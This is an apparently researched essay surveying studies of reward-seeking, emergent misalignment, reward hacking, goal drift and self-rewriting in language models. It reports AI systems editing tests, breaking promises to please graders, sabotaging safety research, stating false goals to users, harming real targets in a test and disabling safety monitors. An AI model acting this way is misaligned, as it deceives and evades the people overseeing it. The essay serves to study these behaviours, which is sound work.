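The account is weakest on the step from preference to action. Its forecast of power-seeking requires agents that work to bring about the outcomes they prefer, and the seven models in the writing competition did not. It also requires agents to stay consistent over a long task, including keeping the same goal throughout, which single answers cannot test.

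Researchers who let models correct their own contradictory choices should therefore also check whether the corrected preferences guide the models' work in a different setting. If the contradictions disappeared but the work did not change, the account would describe models' answers to questions better than their actions.

For now, a company should not rely on its software agent's stated preferences to predict what it will do. An agent may edit tests to make them pass even if it consistently ranks honest test results above passing ones. Another may never act on the alarming preferences it states.

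## Do trained models pursue reward, act from habit or play a character?

A coding agent that edits its tests may be pursuing a high score, acting from a habit triggered by error messages, or playing a character who cuts corners. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations with two kinds of experiment. One changes what a model believes its grader rewards, and the other trains a model in one narrow behaviour and checks how far the effects spread.

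The accounts expect different results:

- On the selection account, a fitness-seeker that wants a high score should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, and so should a schemer that needs the score. A kludge should carry on as before. Narrow training should affect other tasks only where the patterns it reinforced are also active.
- On the shard account, a new belief about the grader matters only if an active shard responds to the grader's approval. The effects of narrow training should be strongest in contexts like the training ones.
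- On the interpolation account, both results depend on the character. A conscientious engineer would keep a promise whatever the grader rewarded. Narrow training in bad behaviour should spread to other things that a person who behaved that way would do, even in situations unlike the training.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

The simplest test for reward-seeking would state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but capable models often recognise that they are being tested. A reward-seeking model can then appear not to seek reward by doing what it expects the test to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sided with users over the grader because it thought it was taking a test that would reward siding with users.

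Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs through training. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model trains on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat some claim as true. They used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, because a model might copy behaviour it had read about.

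In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. In one large model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents that described Claude as never hacking lowered it to 3.5%. These results support the interpolation account, because the models seem to have learned what their character is like and behaved accordingly. But the effects became much weaker after realistic post-training.

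Changing one belief is not enough to measure reward-seeking. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it may want reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party, such as users. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure of reward-seeking is

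$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(G_f, U_{\neg f}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G_{\neg f}, U_f), \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R},$$

where $G$ stands for the grader and $U$ for users. A positive result means that the model follows the grader more than it follows users. The logarithm of the odds is useful because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That explanation is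 plausible, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the measure more than its absolute level.

### A broken promise

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different points in an RL run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed much less when those three conflicted with one another, so RL had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

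Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

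| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

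The late checkpoint broke the promise at about the same high rate whether it had read no documents or documents saying that the grader rewards completion. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

A fixed habit of breaking promises cannot explain a fall from 87% to 9% when the task stays the same. A character who values honesty for its own sake cannot explain it either, because that character would keep the promise in both cases. But the model could be playing an ambitious employee who does whatever gets a good review. The experiment shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, but not whether the model was playing a character.

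### From a habit of hacking to an interest in the grader

Reward hacking can be a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. Højmark and colleagues looked for something broader in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both models had learned to edit the test files.

In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood Research had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had become more reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

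The documents covered only coding style and never mentioned editing tests. A narrow habit of editing tests would not make a model more responsive to the grader's preferred way of writing lists, so these models had probably learned something more general. A company that rewards an agent for editing tests might therefore also change the agent's behaviour on tasks that have no tests to edit.

### Reward as an end or as a means

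Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by its effect on behaviour, so their measure cannot show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may be a schemer that needs approval to reach another goal. Either kind of model would break the promise when the grader rewards completion and keep it when the grader rewards honesty.

To distinguish a model that values its score from a schemer, researchers need a case in which the score serves no further purpose. Suppose a model believes that a grader will score its work but that nobody will use the score to train it or decide whether to deploy it. A model that values the score should still try to raise it, while a schemer should have no reason to. Researchers would have to make sure the model believed that the score would not be used, which may be difficult with a model that suspects it is being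 tested.

The increase in reward-seeking also varied by context. It was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise test, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma. The models may have sought reward less in those settings, or may have failed to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation. A model might think about graders when it writes code and rely on habits of pleasing the user when it chats. Shard theory can describe this as a desire for approval that coding tasks activate.

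The evidence for growth comes from a single RL run and mostly from short tasks. This evidence doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because the checkpoints had no safety training. But it does refute the view that RL gives language models only habits, with no consideration of the grader.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the models deceived users, gave malicious advice and in one example praised the Nazis.

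The most informative control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. The misalignment depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it, as the persona selection model predicts.

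Evans explained that an assistant who is kind and honest about everything except Python would be a very strange character, and that few people in pretraining text are like that. A generally malicious character also fits the flawed code and is more common. But a habit of writing bad code would fit the training examples too, and Evans acknowledged that networks can learn such narrow behaviour. The explanation is incomplete because it does not show why the model learns the malicious character instead of the narrow habit.

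A second experiment is harder to explain by habit. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Hitler and to express his political views. Because the researchers had kept politics out of the training examples, the model had not been trained to express those views and must have inferred them from what it already knew about him. This is strong evidence that learning a character from details about one subject can change a model's behaviour on another. However, the model learned by imitating examples, so the experiment does not show how common such inferences are in RL.

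Other researchers have looked for the characters inside models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

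Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the researchers could also use the features to return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The documents most closely connected to the features, out of a million from the web, included recurring stories about villains and domination.

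These experiments show that harmful fine-tuning can draw on something the model learned earlier, probably in large part from fiction. They do not establish that the directions represent complete characters, because a direction that makes answers more malicious might represent only malice, which many characters share.

### Characters that appear only in some contexts

Models trained on harmful data do not reliably misbehave in every context or recognise themselves as misaligned, as we would expect if the training simply gave them a villainous persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. This does not refute the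 persona reading, since a deceptive villain might also claim to be good, but it makes a model's description of itself a poor guide to its behaviour.

Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well a model would behave on a particular question after harmful training from its internal activity on that question before the training. The more this activity overlapped with activity on the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to change the two. We would expect this under shard theory and under the version of the interpolation account that concerns closeness to training examples.

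In the clearest example of context affecting behaviour, Evans's team trained a model on seafood recipes with harmful ingredients and ordinary recipes for other dishes. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry.

Shard theory explains why the sea triggered the bad behaviour. The persona selection model more easily explains why the model went beyond recipes and recommended theft, which nothing in its training had taught it to do. That account can also accommodate the trigger, because the harmless meat recipes are evidence against a character who poisons everybody. The trained model seems to have learned which character to play in which context, and a forecaster needs both accounts to predict that.

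This kind of misalignment is easy to miss. If one test question in 200 mentions the sea, a test of 100 independently chosen questions has about a 61% chance ($0.995^{100}$) of never mentioning it. A developer might run that test several times with fresh questions and find nothing wrong, while users who ask about the sea, such as those on fishing trips, would find the problem quickly.

### Reward hacking in realistic training

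In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* described a more realistic route to misalignment than fine-tuning a model on deliberately harmful examples. The researchers gave a model information about possible reward hacks, then trained it with RL on coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to hack. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that at about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

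Evans told Qureshi that when users asked such a model about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible. It then told them that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant.

The selection account explains the hacking, because hacking got high scores, but it does not by itself explain the sabotage, which earned no such scores. Selecting for hacking could also have spread the sabotage if the two tend to go together. Under the persona selection model they would, because a character who cheats whenever it can is also more likely to obstruct people trying to catch cheats. The shard account predicts a narrower effect unless the hacking and the sabotage share some learned influence, such as a general willingness to get round obstacles.

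Anthropic did not release the model or the environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to replicate the work with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) describes their attempt. They trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems that a model could pass with any of three hacks. One hack made the program exit with a success signal before the tests ran.

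Most of the models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. One version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials of one test, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In two of the four models, training on documents about reward hacking increased misalignment even before RL, which Anthropic had not found in its own model.

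Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised three tricks without learning any general interest in reward. They also suggest that open models may have a weaker sense of being a particular character and may not think of hacking as wrong. On the persona reading, a model that does not think hacking is wrong has no reason to infer from its hacking that it is a bad character. These are reasonable guesses made after the results, and nobody has yet tested them by giving the same open model a stronger character before RL.

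Golechha and colleagues found that a misaligned Olmo model's behaviour improved more when they told it that it was being evaluated than when they told it to act ethically. The samples were small and the comparison covered only two models. If the effect is real, the model's good behaviour depended more on whether a grader might be watching than on being reminded of its values.

### Changing what a bad action implies

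If a model generalises from what its actions imply, developers can try to change what those actions imply. Inoculation prompting does this by permitting or requesting a bad behaviour during training. The model may still learn the behaviour, but it is less likely to show it, or other kinds of misalignment, once the instruction is removed. Betley and colleagues' security course worked in much the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that Anthropic's study used a version of the method to reduce misalignment from reward hacking.

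The persona and selection accounts both predict this, because an obedient model that has permission to hack will do so as readily as a malicious one. Højmark and colleagues add that permission narrows the gap between what the grader rewards and what the developers want, so the model gets less practice in choosing one over the other.

Shard theory suggests a less reassuring explanation, that the instruction has become part of the context that activates a bad habit. The habit doesn't show in ordinary use because the instruction is missing, and it should return when a prompt contains something similar. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern the same year. Inoculation prompting, mixing in good data and later harmless training all hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the training data.

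This weakens the claim that permission prevents a model from learning a bad character at all. The method can still help, because confining a bad behaviour to rare contexts is better than having it everywhere, provided that developers know which contexts those are.

Golechha and colleagues' own test was also discouraging. They trained a model with six instructions, some permitting hacking and some forbidding it. The model learned to hack under all of them, and models given permission to hack behaved worst on two of the tests. They caution that the result was unclear and that another training setting may have kept misalignment low throughout. A company that uses inoculation prompting should therefore test its agent on prompts that closely resemble the training prompts, including some that seem to permit hacking but don't quite do so.

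### Rewarding good behaviour

Narrow training can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's RL data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

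In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 13.6% to 40%. Its score on Betley and colleagues' misalignment questions rose by only 3.7 points, which could easily be chance.

The model hacked less when it wrote code, which a habit of giving careful medical advice would not explain. The conversations alone do not explain it either. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness in the same kind of conversations, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The trained model refused more requests on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only cases in which neither model refused.

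On the persona reading, rewarding honesty in one field makes an honest character more likely in every field. Yet reward-seeking could produce many of the same results. A reward-seeking model may have learned from the health conversations that graders like honesty, and may then be honest wherever it suspects a grader. Jagadeesh and colleagues found improvements on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which makes it less likely that the model was only recognising artificial tests. But the model could still be seeking reward if it suspects a grader in every conversation and expects all graders to have the same preferences.

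Researchers could help to settle this by using contrastive documents to teach one copy of the model trained on health conversations that graders now reward task completion over honesty, and another copy the reverse. If both copies stayed honest, the health training had probably strengthened honesty itself. If their behaviour split as the late o3 checkpoint's did, the health training had mainly taught the model what graders reward.

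Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour would last through further training on bad medical advice. The model's score on the general misalignment questions fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any RL. This comparison doesn't rule out that a large amount of ordinary RL would have given the same protection.

### Knowing that an act is harmful

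A model may also recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions against real people during a test. AISI runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off. It returned the model to a point partway through the task and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often judged that continuing would be harmful, but this judgement often did not stop it, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

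Evidence that the targets were real did not make the model act less often. The model tended to conclude wrongly that they were simulated, and it never mistook simulated targets for real ones. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) that three other models took the same kind of action much less often in similar replays.

All three accounts can explain the gap between judgement and action. If the model pursues success at its task, it may register the harm but give it little weight. On the shard account, a direct question about harm may activate an influence that the task does not. If the model is playing a character, that character may be someone who makes excuses, as many people in human-written text do. AISI cautioned that written reasoning cannot establish what drove the model, and that the analysis covered only cybersecurity tests.

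Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by asking the question about harm within the task, just before the model acts. If answering it made the model stop, the lack of such a cue would be a likely cause of the earlier behaviour. If the model answered correctly and went ahead, they could then change what it believed the grader rewarded and see whether that stopped it.

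## Do an agent's goals stay fixed during long tasks and reflection?

An agent that works for weeks, keeps notes and thinks about its own aims may not finish with the goals it started with. It might notice that its goals conflict and merge them into one. It might go on wanting different things in different contexts, however capable it becomes. Its goals might also drift in no particular direction as the contents of its memory change. Researchers have run far more experiments on drift than on merging, so the cases for and against merging still rest mainly on argument rather than experimental evidence.

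### The case for a single goal

Some AI safety researchers argue that context-dependent goals are unstable in a capable agent. Their argument has four premises:

1. Long, hard work such as scientific research requires an agent to choose actions because of the results it predicts, since otherwise it could not get past obstacles it had never met.
2. An agent whose goals change with context will sometimes waste or undo its own work.
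3. A capable agent will notice this.
4. It will want to stop the waste, and will be able to.

If all four are true, capable agents are under pressure to adopt one goal that holds everywhere.

Critics accept the first premise but think it supports only a modest conclusion. They argue that an agent can pursue its current goal skilfully without having the same goal in every context, and that it can be very good at research without applying all of its ability to a single goal.

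The second premise depends on how much the agent's contexts interfere with each other. Suppose an agent spends half its time on goal A and half on goal B. Each hour spent on one goal advances it by 1 unit and sets the other back by $u$ units. On average, each goal then advances by

$$\frac{1-u}{2}$$

units an hour. If $u = 0.8$, that is 0.1 units, and ending the interference would raise it to 0.5. If $u = 0.02$, each goal already advances by 0.49 units an hour, so the agent has almost nothing to gain. The argument is therefore strong for an agent whose goals compete for the same files or money, and weak for one that writes code in the morning and answers customers' letters in the afternoon.

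An agent can end even severe interference between two goals without merging them. It could adopt a rule about when to pursue each, much like the bargains the equilibrium account describes.

The fourth premise is doubtful for people. Many notice that they save money during the week and squander it at weekends, yet they keep doing it all their lives. But people cannot edit their own brains, while an AI agent may be able to edit its notes, its standing instructions or the data that will train its successor. Defenders of the argument concede that they don't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is or how hard such inconsistencies are to remove. They claim only that this pressure makes a single goal likely eventually.

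### How habits could become a goal

A related argument concerns how merging could happen in an agent made of shards. Suppose a software agent habitually rereads a file before overwriting it. At first, the part of the agent that makes plans has no access to the reason for this habit. By observing its own behaviour, the agent can turn the habit into an explicit rule. The rule is more useful than the habit because the agent can plan around it, teach it to other copies and adapt it to databases.

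The agent can then ask what the rule is for. It might conclude that it wants to avoid destroying its colleagues' work, and think of other ways to do that, such as making backups. After doing the same with its other habits, it could treat the resulting aims as clues to a more general one, such as being useful to the company. If it continued, it would end up with one goal or a weighted sum of a few aims that it could not reduce further.

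Advocates of this argument expect varied training to favour agents that work out what their habits are for, because those agents can invent new habits when the old ones fail. They also expect the goal such an agent ends up with to differ somewhat from what the grader rewarded. Before settling on that goal, the agent might overrule a habit that protected people because it could find no purpose for the habit.

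The early steps are plausible, and people take them too. The later steps are less plausible because a set of habits usually fits more than one purpose. Rereading files, running tests and reporting failures all fit "keep the software working", "avoid blame" and "please whoever grades the work". The coin runner's behaviour in training also fitted two goals. An agent that studies its own habits can no more tell from them which goal is right than an outside observer can, and two copies could infer different goals from identical habits.

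Critics also ask why the planner should be in charge. It might be only a tool for pursuing the shards' goals, and planning might stop once those goals are met. If a shard's goal is to get a limited amount of something, it gives the agent no obvious reason to maximise anything. Advocates reply that the agent could still maximise its chance of getting that amount, like the agent that kept building backup generators. That is possible, but it assumes the agent already tries to make its success as certain as it can.

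### An agent that asks why it obeys

AI safety writer Seth Herd applies these ideas to language models in the 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. Herd imagines "SuperClaude", a successor to Anthropic's Claude models that has a somewhat better memory, does well on long tasks, and starts out kind and honest. A user asks it to evaluate a product. After sorting the reviews, it asks itself why it was doing that, and recalls that the user wanted to know how good the product is.

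Usually SuperClaude would then give its answer. But it might also ask why it does what users want, because its training has taught it to trace each subgoal back to a purpose, and only a kind of label distinguishes the user's request from the subgoals below it.

Herd lists several conclusions an agent could reach about its goals. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its creators intended. It might reinterpret helpfulness as following whatever suggestions appear earlier in its context, which would not require any humans. It might decide that harmlessness matters most and that it should force people to be safe. It might also notice that its habits imply different goals in different contexts, and try to combine those goals.

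A goal can change in this way without further training. When SuperClaude reasons about how its goals would apply if it ran the world, it considers situations far outside its training, so reflection itself causes a distribution shift. Herd doubts that RL on long tasks would prevent this, because such training teaches a model to persist with whatever goal a prompt contains and does not protect any particular goal.

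Even if the question comes up very rarely, it will arise regularly in a heavily used service. But most of the agent's conclusions would disappear when the task ended. They would have lasting effects only if the agent stored them where it or other copies would read them again.

With such a memory, reflection might also stop goals from changing. An agent with several open-ended goals could realise that they compete for its time and that a later version of itself might drop some of them. It would then have a reason to rank its goals and bind its future self to the ranking. Herd once hoped that this would preserve the goals developers had trained, but now thinks an agent would probably re-examine its goals before fixing them. When Herd raised the topic with Claude Opus 4.1, the model suggested restraining its future self in this way. This shows that a current model can think of the idea, but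 not that it would act on it.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested the effects of reasoning about goals. The scenario is plausible, but nobody has measured how likely each step is.

### Drift in a stock-trading simulation

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made language models manage a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. News articles and emails pressed each model towards the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. The researchers tested four models, 20 times in each setting, and calculated

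$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e),$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that a model invested in line with its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the share it invested without any pressure. If a model invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2.

After 30 simulated quarters, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models with the emissions goal. A prompt that called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift, so the models probably treated a loosely worded goal as open to interpretation. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by describing the pension funds that higher profits would help.

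A second experiment tested whether models told to seek profit as a means of reducing emissions would come to treat profit as the goal. They had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought across 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or word-fragments) of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When Arike and colleagues added pressure and asked GPT-4o mini at the end what its goal was, it usually gave one that resembled profit. Of all the results in these experiments, this came closest to showing one goal replace another.

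The model may have drifted because it imitated its own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They call this only suggestive evidence, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. The imitation explanation fits the interpolation account fairly well, since a model that continues the pattern in front of it can seem to have adopted a new goal.

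Newer models did better, but not in every setting. Menon, Saebo and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 quarters when they gave the more explicit prompt to models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026). They then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal within 10 quarters.

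Many of the other models could name the right goal. After a period of cutting emissions, they put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift. It seems better to call it a failure to act on a goal the models knew, since they had neither forgotten it nor adopted another.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) after 15 quarters without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasoned first usually switched to the new one. A model that keeps to its goal for 30 quarters may therefore be repeating its earlier behaviour, which is a weaker kind of stability than checking each decision against the goal. GPT-5.1 passed both tests, so repetition does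 not explain its results.

Inherited drift was much weaker when Menon and colleagues had models order patients in a simulated emergency room. After pressure alone, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover. The task was simpler and there were fewer runs, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Either way, a company that lets one agent continue another's work should not assume that a stronger successor will correct a weaker agent's mistakes.

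### Instructions against trained values

Agents can also depart from their instructions because they have competing values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with ten runs for each condition. The models had a standing instruction to put one value above another, such as speed over security, while the code contained comments in favour of the opposite priority.

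When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. When these were reversed, it showed no comparable drift. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to share raw user data much more readily than one to protect it. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exposed private data after reading comments in favour of doing so.

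In the clearest cases, another model reviewing the agents' work judged the violations to be deliberate, so the agents had not forgotten the rule. It is less clear that they broke it because of a trained value. Some of the comments claimed to come from lawyers or security reviewers, and an obedient agent might reasonably conclude that these comments replaced the older instruction. But that alone would not explain why persuasion worked better in one direction.

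These results favour context-dependence. A value that had little effect on the first task came to dominate after enough reminders, as shard theory would predict. But an agent with the single goal of obeying the company could behave the same way if the comments changed its beliefs about what the company wanted. Researchers could test this by having the company confirm the original instruction after each comment. An agent that wanted to obey should then return to that instruction.

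### Forgetting and remembering

Long tasks often produce more text than a model can read at once, so the surrounding software replaces older text with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how this affects whether agents follow rules. In one scenario, an agent must not send email outside the company. It refuses to email a contract to an external lawyer, works on other things for a while, and then receives the same request again.

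None of the seven models broke a rule when they could see the full history. After one round of summarising, they broke the rules in 30% of trials. Chen had other models check 81 of the summaries. Agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 40% of the rules it left out. When the software restored a copy of the rule after each summary, violations fell to zero.

This is the clearest case of forgetting, with no sign that the agents' goals changed. Summarising had much less effect on rules that models follow because of their training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Repeated summaries would make the problem worse. If a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

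OpenAI reported a similar weakness in July 2026. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Some behaviour that looks like a change of goal is therefore a memory problem that developers can fix.

Drift need not keep growing, either. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far three small or medium-sized open models departed from a stronger model that kept the user's goal in mind. The gap levelled off within about ten turns, and reminders of the goal reduced it. They modelled the change from one turn to the next as

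$$\Delta D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise},$$

where $D_t$ is the gap at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, the gap tends to return to $D^* = -a/b$. For one model, reminders lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force, which would suit the control-loop account. However, random variation around a fixed level also gives a negative $b$, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The effect of the reminders is better evidence that the gap can be controlled, though conversations this short reveal little about work that lasts for days.

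Memory can also lead an agent to apply a motive to unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored notes about a user's personality, such as a dislike of spending money, and had them choose settings for unrelated professional tasks. The notes led to worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored details about users also shifted models' reasoning on open-ended questions, though only in single replies from small and medium-sized models.

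In these experiments, a preference spread because the agent failed to notice that it was irrelevant. A preference that applies everywhere can look like a unified goal, but the agent had not reflected or resolved any conflict. An agent's habits could spread in a similar way. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a clumsy workaround as the proper method and then stops looking for a better one. If copies share a memory, one agent's mistake could become common practice. If developers then train later models on these records, the models could learn the practice, and deleting the notes would no longer remove it.

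Drift is hard to catch early because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it builds up from actions that each seem reasonable at the time.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

One recent experiment comes closer to testing reflection. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov set no goal in some of the 54 runs, asked the model to make itself happier in others, and asked it to make itself better in the rest. Runs were normally limited to 20 versions.

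Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all 18 of their runs, after an average of about three versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine, and still had not stopped when Stroganov extended one of its runs to 101 versions. About 30% of the distinct words in each new version were new, but many of the changes were trivial, such as replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" in a heading. Honesty, clarity and curiosity persisted as stated values in all six models.

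GPT-4o's wording drifted without direction while its stated values stayed much the same. This is some evidence against the idea that reflection quickly leads models to strange goals. It is weak evidence about their motives, because Stroganov measured the text of the prompts and did not test whether the models acted on them. Each model also kept the same weights throughout, so its trained tendencies were the same each time it wrote a new version.

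The experiment doesn't test merging either, because honesty, clarity and curiosity rarely conflict and the models had little to reconcile. Context did affect when some models stopped. GPT-5.1, for example, finished every run that had no assigned goal and none of the runs about happiness. In the happiness runs, it kept adding permissions for itself to have positive feelings, until one prompt reached about 2,800 words.

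### Persistence or a separate goal

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions during routine coding work and that it could not yet explain why, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The agents may have been overzealous about their tasks or had a separate tendency to avoid oversight.

When a forbidden step also helps with the task, taking it is weak evidence about whether an agent was overzealous or wanted to avoid oversight. Suppose an overzealous agent would take the step in 40% of such cases and an agent that wanted to avoid oversight would take it in 50%. Each incident then multiplies the odds that the agent wanted to avoid oversight by only 1.25, and three independent incidents roughly double them. If the step didn't help with the task, an overzealous agent might take it only 2% of the time. A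 single incident would then multiply the odds by 25, assuming an agent that wanted to avoid oversight would still take the step 50% of the time.

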